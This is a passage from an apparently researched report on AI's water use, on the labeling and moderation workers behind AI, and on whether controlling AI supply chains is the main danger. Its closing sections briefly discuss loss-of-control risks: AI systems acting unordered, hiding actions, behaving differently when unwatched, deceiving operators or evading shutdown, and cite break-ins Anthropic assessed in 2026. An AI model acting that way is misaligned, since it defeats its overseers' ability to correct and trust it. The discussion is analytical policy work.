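The high total is about 24 times the low one. Masanet combined figures from several sources to see what was possible, so the gap in this example is not a disagreement between two published studies. The two electricity forecasts account for a factor of two, and the assumptions about cooling and power plants account for the remaining factor of nearly twelve. The gap could have been wider, because some published electricity forecasts differ by more than the two he used.

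The low case assumes a large shift to liquid cooling and leaves out hydropower. The high figure for power plants is based on data from 1995 to 2000, before the United States closed many of its coal plants. The true figure therefore probably lies well inside the range, but a journalist who reads only one study will not know where.

Several of Masanet's 14 practices would prevent common mistakes. Authors should state whether they mean withdrawal or consumption, disclose how they treated hydropower, give a range and compare like with like. For example, comparing the water a data center evaporates with all the water entering a house is misleading. He finds that many of the 31 studies are reasonably open about their methods, but many fail to justify their assumptions or to use data that fit the places and years they describe. He designed the scoring himself, but he published his reasons for each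 score so that others can check them.

### The United Nations University's trillions

Aczel and her co-authors estimate that generating electricity for data centers used 4.5 trillion liters of water in 2025 and will use 9.3 trillion in 2030. These totals exclude on-site cooling. AI accounted for more than 900 billion liters in 2025 and could account for 3.7 trillion in 2030.

The totals imply about 10 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the highest assumption in Masanet's table and nearly eight times what the local power company in Texas reported for Olmo 3. The UN University study multiplied data centers' electricity use by a world average for the water used in power generation. But nearly half of the world's data centers are in the United States, where generating electricity takes at least 43 percent less water than average, according to the same study. The totals are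 therefore probably too high for the places where data centers are located.

Other estimates of AI's water use are lower. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the footprint of computing, estimated that AI used between 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters in 2025, including water used in power generation, according to TechYes. The UN University figure is within a factor of three of his lowest estimate, which is mildly reassuring given how much the methods differ.

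The accompanying press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), states that AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, but that figure covers all data centers. For AI alone, Aczel and her co-authors give a little over 500 million people, assuming a bare minimum of about 20 liters each per day. Residents of a Chilean town use around 160 liters a day, and at that rate the same water would serve some 64 million people. All of these comparisons are arithmetically sound, but the headline figure is twenty times the last one, so a reader who saw only one of them could get a very different impression of AI's water use.

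The report argues that what helps the climate can harm something else. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72 percent on average, but it increases water use more than thirtyfold and land use a hundredfold. Brazil's electricity produces 77 percent less carbon than the world average but uses nearly three times as much water, because so much of it comes from dams. A company that advertises running its AI on renewable power may have lowered its carbon emissions by using more water, which is the kind of shift that critics of extraction look for.

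### A bottle of water for an email

Many people remember AI's water use by the claim that writing one email with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. The figure comes from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and Masley traces its history in *I might have found the specific way*. In 2023, Ren and his colleagues estimated that 10 to 50 GPT-3 prompts would together use a bottle of water, or 10 to 50 milliliters each. The next year, he worked with the Washington Post on an estimate for GPT-4 and got 519 milliliters for a 100-word email, which Fortune and other outlets repeated.

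Ren told Sentient that he had relied on a mid-2024 energy estimate from EcoLogits, an organization that tracks the footprint of AI services, and on technology companies' disclosures about their cooling. EcoLogits has since revised its figures, and in 2026 it put the water use of an email written by ChatGPT at 6.11 milliliters. Ren attributes the change to newer methods and data, and considers it broadly consistent with the 33-fold gain in energy efficiency that Google has reported. He now estimates that an average chatbot prompt uses about 15 milliliters, including water used at power plants.

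A 33-fold gain alone would bring 519 milliliters down to about 16, close to Ren's new figure. But EcoLogits's estimate has fallen 85-fold, so better machines can't explain the whole revision, and the original number was probably too high even in 2024. Companies give even lower figures. OpenAI's Sam Altman has written that an average query uses a fifteenth of a teaspoon, or about a third of a milliliter. WIRED noted that he did not define an average query or say whether he had included training.

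At 15 milliliters each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts use about 14 billion liters of water a year worldwide, less than three times what the residents of one suburb of Santiago use. At 519 milliliters each, they would use 474 billion liters, more than de Vries-Gao's low estimate for all AI. People probably don't need to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But long reports, videos and automated agents use far more than short answers do, and knowing the water use per prompt doesn't help a town decide whether to let a data center connect to its pipes.

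### Cerrillos, corrected

The best-known dispute about a single data center concerns the one Google planned for Cerrillos. Because of a unit error, Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's 88,000 residents.

The error was in Hao's figure for the residents' water use, not the figure for the data center. Google had told the Chilean government that the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. For the residents, Hao relied on a government document that gave their use in 2019 as about 5.1 million liters. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Andy Masley (2025), who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., divided the residents' figure by the population and got less than a fifth of a liter a day per person, which is not enough to stay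 alive.

The document's figure was labeled "liters" but should have been in cubic meters, each of which holds 1,000 liters. Hao (2025) confirmed the error and published a correction that December. With the right units, residents used 5.10 billion liters. The data center could have used 5.33 billion, about 4.5% more than all the residents of Cerrillos put together.

They still disagree about the 169 liters. Masley points out that this was the most Google would have been allowed to draw, and that companies request enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Google had a permit of the same size in The Dalles, Oregon, where it used 275 million gallons in a year, about a fifth of the maximum. He assumes slightly more for Cerrillos, a million gallons a day. He estimates this would have added 3 percent to demand on the water system, which serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and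 its neighbors. That is as much water as 19,500 people use, a number equal to about 22 percent of the population of Cerrillos.

He also makes an arithmetic error. A million gallons a day is about 1.39 billion liters a year, not the 1.77 billion he writes. Dividing the correct amount by the residents' 5.10 billion gives 0.27. The difference is minor, and either ratio is far below 1.045.

The comparison with Oregon is a larger weakness, because it relies on a single town. Masley argues that The Dalles has hotter summers, but he seems to have compared an afternoon high in Oregon with an all-day average in Chile, where January afternoons are nearly as warm. He also says that actual water use is always well below the permitted amount, but forecasts, at least, can be too low. Aczel and her co-authors report that Microsoft's data center at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million liters in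 2021, a drought year, after earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

Hao declined to apply any discount. She argues that scientists have not agreed on one, and that a company can ask for more water after it has built a data center. Amazon did so in Aragon, Spain, where it requested 48 percent more water for three existing data centers and cited climate change as a reason. In her corrected sentence, Hao writes that the center "could use" more water than the residents do. This is accurate, but most readers will probably take it as a prediction, and adding the word "maximum" would make it clearer.

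Masley's average is the better guide to whether wells will run low, because an aquifer responds to how much people take over months and years. The maximum matters to the engineers who run pipes and treatment plants, which have to handle the day of highest demand. Akinade and his co-authors, who include Ren, report that a data center's peak demand can be 6 to 30 times its average, against 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers. The Cerrillos center's actual use will remain unknown, because Google abandoned the plan in 2024 after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

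Hao also corrected a second passage, about AI as a whole. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Ren's team had projected that AI would withdraw that much water but consume only about a tenth of it, because power plants return most of the water they take. Masley adds that only about 3 percent of the original figure would be drinking water used inside data centers. Hao now refers to water use instead of consumption, and mentions electricity as well as cooling.

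### The same center on another river

Masley shows that several alarming numbers were wrong, and argues more broadly that AI uses little water compared with other industries. That is true of the United States as a whole, where Akinade and his co-authors expect data centers to add only 0.6 to 1.1 percent to public water withdrawals by 2030. But they argue against judging the problem nationally, because withdrawing water, unlike emitting carbon dioxide, does its damage locally.

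They illustrate this with a withdrawal of 14 million liters a day, which happens to be almost exactly the maximum for Cerrillos. In a drought, that would be 0.05 percent of the water available from the Missouri River and 104 percent of the water available from the Salt River in Arizona. They also compared ten American sites and found that cooling a single data center would use between 0.2 and 134 percent of the local utility's peak capacity. The city of Lebanon, Indiana, expects to need six years of construction before it can supply all the water Meta wants for its campus there.

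The river figures exaggerate the threat to local water supplies in some places. Phoenix imports much of its water from the Colorado River, so a data center there could use more water than the Salt River carries in a drought without cutting off residents' supply. But the Colorado is also badly overused, and importing water only moves the shortage elsewhere. The utility comparison is more useful to a town because it measures what the pipes can deliver and the town can check it.

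Aczel and her co-authors include a satellite picture of a shrunken reservoir in Querétaro and write that data centers are adding to the pressure on local water supplies. The picture shows a drought, but it doesn't prove that data centers caused the shortage. Valdivia went to Querétaro and could not find out how much water any of the centers used, and without that number nobody can calculate their share of the shortage.

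Data centers' water use is often compared with that of golf courses. Arizona has more than 370 courses, and WIRED reports that an American course can use anywhere from 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day. Google's data center with the highest water use, in Iowa, consumed an average of about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, and most of its others used far less. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that data centers are uniquely wasteful, but it is less useful to a town with a falling water table, which may have good reason to object to both. Koomey argues that water prices reflect a time when water was more plentiful, so neither golf clubs nor Google pay what it is now worth to their neighbors.

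Sameer Shah, who teaches sustainability, doubts that better measurement would settle much. He argues in *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring*, published in Water Alternatives, that research on how many liters data centers use encourages people to see the whole conflict as one about water volume, which companies can then answer with equipment. In June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive compared the annual water use of its most advanced data centers to that of a single restaurant. Shah thinks such claims could speed up construction without addressing people's other objections, which include inequality, health and what their town will become.

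Shah suggests this but has not tested it. Some opponents surely care mainly about their wells, and a dry-cooled building should satisfy them if the company keeps its word. But he is right that who gets a say is a separate question from efficiency, and even judging efficiency requires numbers that companies have been slow to release. Residents of Cerrillos learned about the 169 liters because a local group read a 347-page filing. The Dalles, Oregon, fought a newspaper in court for months to keep Google's water use secret, and Masley's estimate uses the figure the city eventually released.

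## How much does AI depend on hidden labor, and on what terms?

Nobody keeps a reliable count of the people who do data work for AI. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and some have contracts that describe them as customer service staff. Most studies are therefore small, and several found their participants through a union or the employer, which limits what we can conclude from their answers.

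### From outlining cars to posing as a chatbot

Self-driving car software learns to recognize pedestrians from pictures in which somebody has outlined them. Annotators draw those outlines, tag objects and transcribe speech. Once a system works, other workers check its output and correct its mistakes, and the corrections become new training data. For a chatbot, workers also write sample answers and rank the model's answers.

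Some of the material that workers label is horrible. A language model picks up abusive and violent text from the web, so its developer may build a second program to screen such text out, and that program needs labeled examples too. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had got its examples from Kenyans who read and classified the text for less than two dollars an hour. Labeling images takes even closer attention. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, told AFP (2025) that labelers have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to draw outlines around them.

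People also sometimes stand in for an AI system. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* mentions workers behind AI sex bots, and some start-ups have hired people to impersonate chatbots. These few cases don't show how common the practice is.

According to a widely repeated estimate, data work takes up about 80 percent of the time spent on an AI project. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) takes the figure from a 2019 industry report, published before ChatGPT. The estimate fits projects in which people label most of the examples. A language model learns mainly from text that nobody labeled, so paid workers supply a much smaller share of its data, though their rankings of its answers strongly affect how it behaves.

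Content moderation makes the dependence even harder to measure. A moderator who removes a beheading video from Facebook is mainly protecting users. But Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that moderators' decisions also become training data for software that detects such videos. Much of the best evidence of harm to data workers concerns moderators, whose work is only partly for AI.

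### Somebody else's employee

Meta hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to moderate Facebook for Africa, and Sama employed most of the moderators. Sama was a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, meaning it took over part of another company's operations, as call centers do. In these arrangements, the client decides what the work is, how fast it must be done and when the contract ends, while the BPO signs the employment contracts. Moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 sued Meta, and Meta's lawyers replied that the company did not employ them and was not based in Kenya, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

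Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union to map the intermediary firms between workers and client companies. They found 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten of the 17 have active operations in Africa, spread over 43 of its 55 countries. Most of the clients are American or European.

The map is more useful as a list of firms than as a measure of the industry's size. It lists Africashore with more than three million employees, which would make it a larger employer than Walmart, and Majorel's Kenyan business with 82,000. Data work also often happens inside ordinary call-center companies, so an office in a country doesn't prove that anyone there labels data for AI.

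Two of the map's creators led a second study, which used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to find out what the contracts say. The GDPR lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues argue that it also protects workers in Africa if their employer moves personal data into or out of Europe. Five workers sent requests between November 2024 and March 2025, two to Sama, which had a Dutch office, and three to Teleperformance, a Paris company that had absorbed Majorel. Both firms first answered that Kenyan law applied, then handed over at least some of the documents.

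Four of the five workers received a contract or an appointment letter. One Teleperformance worker was listed as a "Swahili customer service representative" and had heard when hired that the job was only translation, but it included content moderation. A Sama moderator's job description included the duty to "assist our community" but did not mention content moderation or traumatic material. Sama's confidentiality agreement covered information about employees and bound workers for five years after they left. Sama renewed one worker's contract for only one week.

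Five people are too few to show how common such terms are, but the findings come from the companies' own documents, not from anyone's memory. The missing warning about traumatic material matters most, because people cannot accept a risk they weren't told about.

A worker on an online platform may have no employer. For his book *Platform Extractivism*, Julian Posada, a researcher at Yale, interviewed 38 data workers, mostly Venezuelans, and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that annotators receive. He argues that AI follows an extractive model that depends on existing inequality between and within countries. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an excerpt from the book, describes a family of four who returned to Venezuela during the pandemic after losing their income in Colombia. The 13-year-old son was the first to open an account on a platform called Hive, where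 he earned 18 cents labeling images of roads, and soon the whole family was working.

On their best day, in December 2020, the family earned $20. Within months, Hive dropped its best-paid task and a second platform, Remotasks, ended its hourly wage. The family had no contract that prevented these changes. By the summer of 2021, their weekly earnings on Hive had fallen below $5, the minimum for a withdrawal. Nobody had dismissed them, but they told Posada that they could not go on, though they were grateful for what they had earned.

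### A dollar an hour, compared with what?

The closest look at pay comes from the fieldwork behind *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. The book also covers workers other than annotators, including a European voice actor who now competes with a cheap synthetic copy of her voice. For their study of Sama, Muldoon and his co-authors interviewed 46 workers and managers connected with three of its centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. Sama invited the researchers and arranged most of the interviews, so they also found current and former workers on their own.

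Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, which it calculated as 27,469 shillings, or $201, a month in Kenya. One worker produced a payslip for 23,805 shillings, and another said newcomers started on 20,000. At about 45 hours a week, 20,000 shillings a month comes to roughly 75 cents an hour, compared with $1.03 for the living wage. A senior manager said everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were counted.

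WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives more recent figures. WageIndicator, which collects data on pay, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers while Meta was ending its contract with Sama. Dollar amounts below are approximate where the original figures were in shillings.

| Study | Workers | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| Muldoon and colleagues | Newcomer at Sama in Kenya, 2023 | $146 |
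| Tighanimine and colleagues | Two at Teleperformance | $230 and $275 |
| Tighanimine and colleagues | Two moderators at Sama, with allowance | $460 |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 56 people, mostly former moderators | 47 of them earned $500 or less |
| WageIndicator | 57 Kenyan data workers, 2026 | $170 for women, $200 for men, on average |

Pidoux and colleagues count 42 people where the table has 47, apparently because they left out five who earned less than $100. They compare these wages with average Kenyan earnings of $590 a month, but a few high salaries can pull up an average, so that figure is a poor guide to what these workers could earn elsewhere.

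WageIndicator uses better benchmarks. After adjusting for hours, it found that 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men it surveyed earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and no women, earned what it calls a Living Tariff, which adds costs that self-employed people pay themselves, such as internet access and insurance.

Another weakness of comparing pay with local wages is that it makes employers look most generous where the economy is worst. Posada's family earned $20 in a day when Venezuela's monthly minimum wage was worth less than $5. By that standard the work paid very well, but a few months later the family could not live on it.

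### Better off and still exploited

The best evidence in the industry's favor is a randomized trial that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran at Sama from 2017 to 2020. According to Muldoon and colleagues, people who got training and a job there earned 40 percent more on average over three years than people who did not. This gain is large, though well short of the 3.6-fold increase that Sama advertised, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the two groups explain it. Workers who had been at other outsourcing companies also told the researchers that Sama was one of the better employers.

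A bargain can help both sides and still be exploitative. If a driver finds a hiker stranded in a snowstorm and charges her $1,000 for a lift, she is better off than if he had driven past, but he has still taken advantage of her. Whether a data company does the same to its workers depends on how it uses its stronger position.

At Sama the imbalance was extreme. Managers said they might have 40,000 applicants at any time, as well as 1,000 former workers waiting unpaid "on the bench" for a new project. Some people who missed their targets worked an unpaid five- or six-hour shift on a Saturday. Interviewees said that managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying maternity leave, and that some managers demanded sex in return for a job. The interviews can't establish how often this happened. If it did happen, these people were exploited by almost any definition,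 regardless of local wages or how much money AI makes.

Exploitation is harder to show by comparing pay with the value the work produces. Simala Leonard, a Kenyan student who worked on Remotasks, called the pay "totally unfair" in Longreads' *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), because models cannot predict well without good labels, yet the engineers get six-figure salaries. The labels are necessary, but so are the chips, the electricity and the engineers. If each necessary input were credited with the full value of the product, the total would be several times what the product is worth.

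According to TIME, OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the data workers took home less than $2. Sama said the rest covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Muldoon and colleagues estimate that directors in Sama's North American offices earned more than $300,000 a year, about 125 times an annotator's pay, though the directors' salary figure comes from a jobs website.

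Sama's founder, Leila Janah, who died in 2020, argued that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. Very high pay might draw teachers and nurses away from jobs their neighbors depend on, but Sama was already attracting graduates at these wages. Its mission was to hire people who had trouble finding formal work, yet nearly everyone the researchers met in Gulu, in northern Uganda, had a bachelor's degree.

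Fairwork, the research project behind the study, scored Sama 0 out of 10 in August 2023. By December the company had raised base pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and stopped monitoring screens, and its score rose to 5. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the score fell to 3 in the next evaluation. Sama could evidently afford better terms when outsiders were checking, which suggests that it had chosen the earlier ones even though the market allowed better.

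### Jobs that workers want to keep

Pidoux and colleagues, who include five members of the moderators' union, write that data workers object to their conditions and not to the work itself. The Data Labelers Association takes a similar position. According to 404 Media, it wants higher pay, better benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. AFP reported in October 2025 that the association had 800 members and was about to publish a code of conduct for labeling platforms. By June 2026 it had 1,100 members.

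People whose springs feed an aqueduct, or whose river runs past a mine, would often be better off if the company left, but most data workers would not, which complicates the comparison with mining. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the contract. WageIndicator's partners at the association then met people who were leaving Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. Miners also lose their pay when a mine shuts, so data workers are more like the miners than the mine's neighbors. Their situation calls for the remedies of labor law, which is consistent with Mezzadra and Neilson's warning about confusing extraction with exploitation.

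A union's official position may not be shared by every worker. Some former workers may have hated the job so much that they want nothing to do with it or the union, and a survey the union circulates is unlikely to reach them.

### What the material does to people

*Meet Mercy and Anita* (Muldoon, Graham and Cant, 2024) describes a moderator called Mercy who was reviewing a video of a fatal car crash when she realized that one of the dead was her grandfather. Other users had posted footage of the same crash, some of it from different angles, so it kept reappearing on her screen as her shift went on.

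Surveys suggest that distress is widespread among moderators. In a survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 54 of the 63 people who answered the relevant question reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. But the respondents were mainly former moderators in Kenya, many of them in dispute with their old employers, and their stress was self-reported, not medically assessed.

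In December 2024, the moderators' lawyers in the court case filed reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Diagnoses are much stronger evidence than questionnaires, but these can't show what share of all moderators fall ill, because everyone examined was suing. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to separate the effect of the videos from that of earlier experiences. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator who began to see his friends' faces in the material within weeks of starting.

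In 2020, Meta agreed to a $52 million settlement with more than 11,000 American moderators over mental health problems, an average of at most about $4,700 each. Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023) says the company then improved conditions for some American moderators but not for those abroad. Settling is not an admission of fault, but it shows that Meta knew of the alleged danger while its contractor was still hiring in Nairobi.

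The findings on moderators don't apply to data work in general. Posada's family labeled roads, supermarket products and furniture, which is unlikely to traumatize anyone. Six in ten WageIndicator respondents called their work mentally exhausting, and the association's members blamed low pay that forces people to take two or three jobs and sit at a screen for 16 hours or more. Higher pay would relieve much of that strain, but it would not have helped Mercy, who needed someone to remove the video from her screen.

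### Kenya's courts and the end of Sama

The legal fight began with Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator at Sama who lost his job after asking for better conditions. His suit accuses Sama and Meta of forced labor and human trafficking, alleging that misleading job advertisements drew people to Nairobi from other countries. Sama called the allegations inaccurate. Early in 2023, Sama stopped moderating for Meta, and Majorel took over the work. Moderators who were losing their jobs sued, claiming that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. That May, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed Africa's first union for content moderators.

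So far the important rulings have been about who can be sued and where, not whether Meta wronged anyone. Musambi (2024) reported in *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya* that Meta had lost its appeal against letting the case go ahead. In a separate case, two Ethiopians accuse Facebook of spreading the hatred that led to the murder of the father of one of them. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a Kenyan judge allowed that case partly because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when they filed. Hiring a contractor was supposed to distance Meta from Kenya, but in that case it helped bring the company under Kenyan law.

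Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has also ruled that outsourced workers in general may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling does little for workers whose contracts are about to end. Kenya has no law on data annotation, and Gathimba argues that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

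Sama itself is now closing. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, revealed in November that the company was selling its assets. Defenders of the industry can fairly say that the workers sued one of the region's better employers until it closed, though Sama had also just lost a contract that employed more than 1,000 people. Former moderators may now have a claim against a company with no money left to pay them. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports a complaint by the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the client keeps the benefit. The group wants compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

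Workers in rich countries can face the same problem. Telus, a Canadian contractor, dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract there. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of these workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The main unions agreed to the layoffs, but a smaller one is suing both companies for what it calls retaliation.

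### Chemists, and models that grade models

As models improve, fewer people can judge their answers. Almost anyone can say which of two emails reads better, but it takes a chemist to find the mistake in a long plan for making a drug. Mercor, an American company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that they earned more than $85 an hour on average. A month earlier Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators and promised to increase its team of specialists tenfold.

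Software can also do some of the rating. In 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, replacing human rankings of which answer is less harmful. People still ranked the answers for helpfulness. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or an automatic test can often score an answer without anyone reading it.

These changes could shrink the low-paid workforce, but the recent layoffs don't prove that they have. The cuts in Nairobi and Barcelona came after a client left. Tighanimine and colleagues also report that Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without paying its workers. A client may leave because software now does the job, another contractor is cheaper, or the client wants to avoid more lawsuits. Without a count of data workers across countries, no one can tell how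 many jobs disappeared and how many moved.

There is better evidence that some low-paid work continues on worse terms. *Data Work Under Big Tech Is a Form of Modern Slavery* (BehanBox, 2026) cites a worker who said that pay on one platform had fallen to a fraction of a dollar for a five-hour task as more people joined. The Data Labelers Association's vice president described a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. Pay this low could reflect competition from software as well as from other workers, since a company has little reason to pay people more than a model would cost for the same work.

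The market also seems to be splitting, though not strictly by education. Most of WageIndicator's respondents had a bachelor's degree, and they earned about $200 a month. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan annotator with eight years' experience, including work on the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, says ordinary employers don't recognize any of it. An American chemist can turn down two dollars an hour because she has other offers, but Mwaura does not know whether he will have a job in a month or two. In June, the association was still looking for companies willing to create new jobs.

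## Does control of the supply chain amount to the danger?

Meta never employed the moderators in Nairobi, yet more than 1,000 people there lost their jobs when it ended its contract with Sama. Critics of extraction see the same pattern across the industry. They argue that AI depends on labor, metals, chips and electricity, so the danger lies with whoever controls these supplies.

AI's dependence on a supply chain doesn't by itself show that control of the chain is the danger. A surgeon depends on the hospital's electricity, and someone who controls the switch could kill a patient, but so could a surgeon who cuts the wrong artery. A critic has to show that somebody can withhold a supply or dictate its terms, and can use this power against people who can't stop it. To show that the people in command are the whole danger, the critic also has to assume that they can control what they build.

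### Who can walk away

A buyer can set terms for a supplier it doesn't own if the supplier needs the contract more than the buyer needs that supplier. Meta could replace Sama far more easily than Sama could replace Meta, and Sama had the same advantage over its staff.

Large technology companies can have a similar hold over smaller ones. The economist Cecilia Rikap, in Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, calls this "control beyond ownership" and examines how Amazon, Microsoft and Google exercise it through cloud computing. A start-up that rents computers from one of them tends to build its software around that company's tools. Switching providers later would require rewriting much of the software, so the cloud company can raise its prices without owning any shares in the start-up.

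The advantage shifts to the supplier when it is hard to replace. NVIDIA can't easily take its most advanced designs to another manufacturer if TSMC raises its prices. Power companies can refuse a customer, as EirGrid has done around Dublin. According to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a guide for campaigners, the utility AEP Ohio also had a moratorium on connecting new data centers until July 2025.

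States can also use their hold over something others need to exert pressure, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence." Nelson (2025) borrows the term in *RARE/EARTH*, her opening remarks for the Princeton workshop on minerals. Her main example is China, which refines most of the world's cobalt. She is less hopeful about the leverage of countries that only mine the ore, because they still export raw materials while richer countries sell the far more valuable technology and set the standards for it. Cobalt would be weak leverage against AI companies in any case, because data centers need so little of it.

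No single party therefore controls everything AI needs. AI companies can usually dictate terms to annotators and outsourcing firms, but they have to bargain with TSMC and grid operators, and they can do little about decisions by the Chinese government. This supports the complaint that AI companies have too much power over the people who work for them indirectly, but not the idea that a few executives control the whole chain.

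### Two fears about control

One fear is that a few people will use AI to gain too much control over everyone else. The other is that people, including those few, will lose control of AI. Either could leave most of humanity with no say over its future, which may be why people so often treat them as one in public debate.

If concentrated control is the main danger, we would expect AI systems to mostly do what their owners want, and the owners to win more and more of their disputes with workers, towns and governments. We would also expect new competitors to fail or to rent from the established companies. The claim would be weaker if suppliers and regulators kept forcing the companies to accept better terms, or if the companies often couldn't control their own systems.

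If loss of control is the main danger, we should expect AI systems to do things nobody ordered, and more capable systems to do them in ways that are harder to detect or reverse. We should expect this in government laboratories and worker-owned cooperatives as well as in corporations. If systems became much more capable over a period of years and still followed their instructions, even when they had good reason to think nobody was watching, that would be evidence against this fear.

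The break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 fit the second set of predictions better. They were a mild case, but they happened even though the company had all the chips and contracts it needed.

The AI Now Institute argues that the industry's path leads to a bad political future "whether or not the technology even works well". It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. The argument holds for some harms. A welfare office can ruin a family by trusting faulty software, and the vendor still gets paid. But a company that hoped to replace a country's civil servants or police would need software that worked. So the most extreme concentration of control depends on very capable AI, as the fear of superintelligence does.

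Reducing the danger of rogue AI can increase the danger of concentrated power, and vice versa. Soldiers may refuse a president's order to fire on a crowd, and researchers who study gradual disempowerment count on such refusals to keep governments accountable. An army of perfectly obedient machines would never refuse. Splitting AI development among dozens of companies would leave each with less power, but safety inspectors would have to watch dozens of laboratories, any of which could make a fatal mistake.

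The extractivist account is weakest where it infers danger from control of the supply chain. A company could own every mine and chip plant on Earth and still fail to control an AI system that pursued its own goals. The company would have more ways to shut the system down, but it would have to notice the problem in time and be willing to lose the money.

### What each side asks of governments

Critics of extraction want companies to disclose how much water and energy each data center uses. They want affected communities to be able to refuse a project before work starts, and data workers to have enforceable rights against the client as well as the contractor. Many also support a temporary halt to new data centers while officials write rules.

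Supply chain due diligence would require a company to look for abuses among its suppliers and try to remedy them. Muldoon and colleagues note that most existing laws are narrower than Germany's. The British and Australian laws, for example, focus on modern slavery and barely cover low pay or polluted rivers. The European Union's broader directive came into force in July 2024, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to narrow it.

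People who fear losing control of AI ask mainly for tests, limits and pauses. Before a company could release a model, outside evaluators would check whether it deceives its operators or evades shutdown. A capability limit would forbid systems above a certain level until developers could show that those systems were safe, and a pause would temporarily stop the training of stronger ones.

The Trump administration, by contrast, has proposed a framework that includes limited regulation of AI and would bar states from passing their own rules, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. That helps with neither concern unless the federal rules turn out to be stricter than the state rules they replace.

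| Measure | Helps with extraction? | Helps with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Water and energy disclosure | Yes | Barely |
| Consent of affected communities | Yes | Only if it slows construction a lot |
| Supply chain due diligence | Yes | No |
| Labor rights for data workers | Yes | A little, if they can check answers more carefully |
| Local data center moratorium | Yes, but the project may move | Very little |
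| National data center moratorium | Yes, within that country | Partly, by slowing growth in computing power |
| Safety tests before release | No | Yes, if the tests are good |
| Capability limits or a training pause | Partly, if companies then build less | Yes |
| Ban on state AI rules | No | No |

The table leaves out side effects. For example, a moratorium in one country could send a project to a drier country where residents have less power to object.

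### Counting chips

The concentration of the supply chain that worries critics of the industry also gives regulators an opportunity. Somebody can copy a finished model in an afternoon, but the chips that train it come from very few factories. Tens of thousands of them in one place need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

Muldoon and his co-authors write mainly about extraction, but they take up several proposals from Girish Sastry and others for governing AI through computing power. A registry would record who holds each advanced chip. Regulators could then see which companies had enough chips to train a very powerful model, and require them to report what they were doing. Regulators could also cap the computing power available to a developer, or make the developer meet safety requirements before training anything new.

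Developers find ways to do more with less computing power, as DeepSeek did, so a cap that stops a dangerous model this year may miss an equally dangerous one next year. A chip registry also has to cover chips that companies have already bought and those that smugglers have moved abroad.

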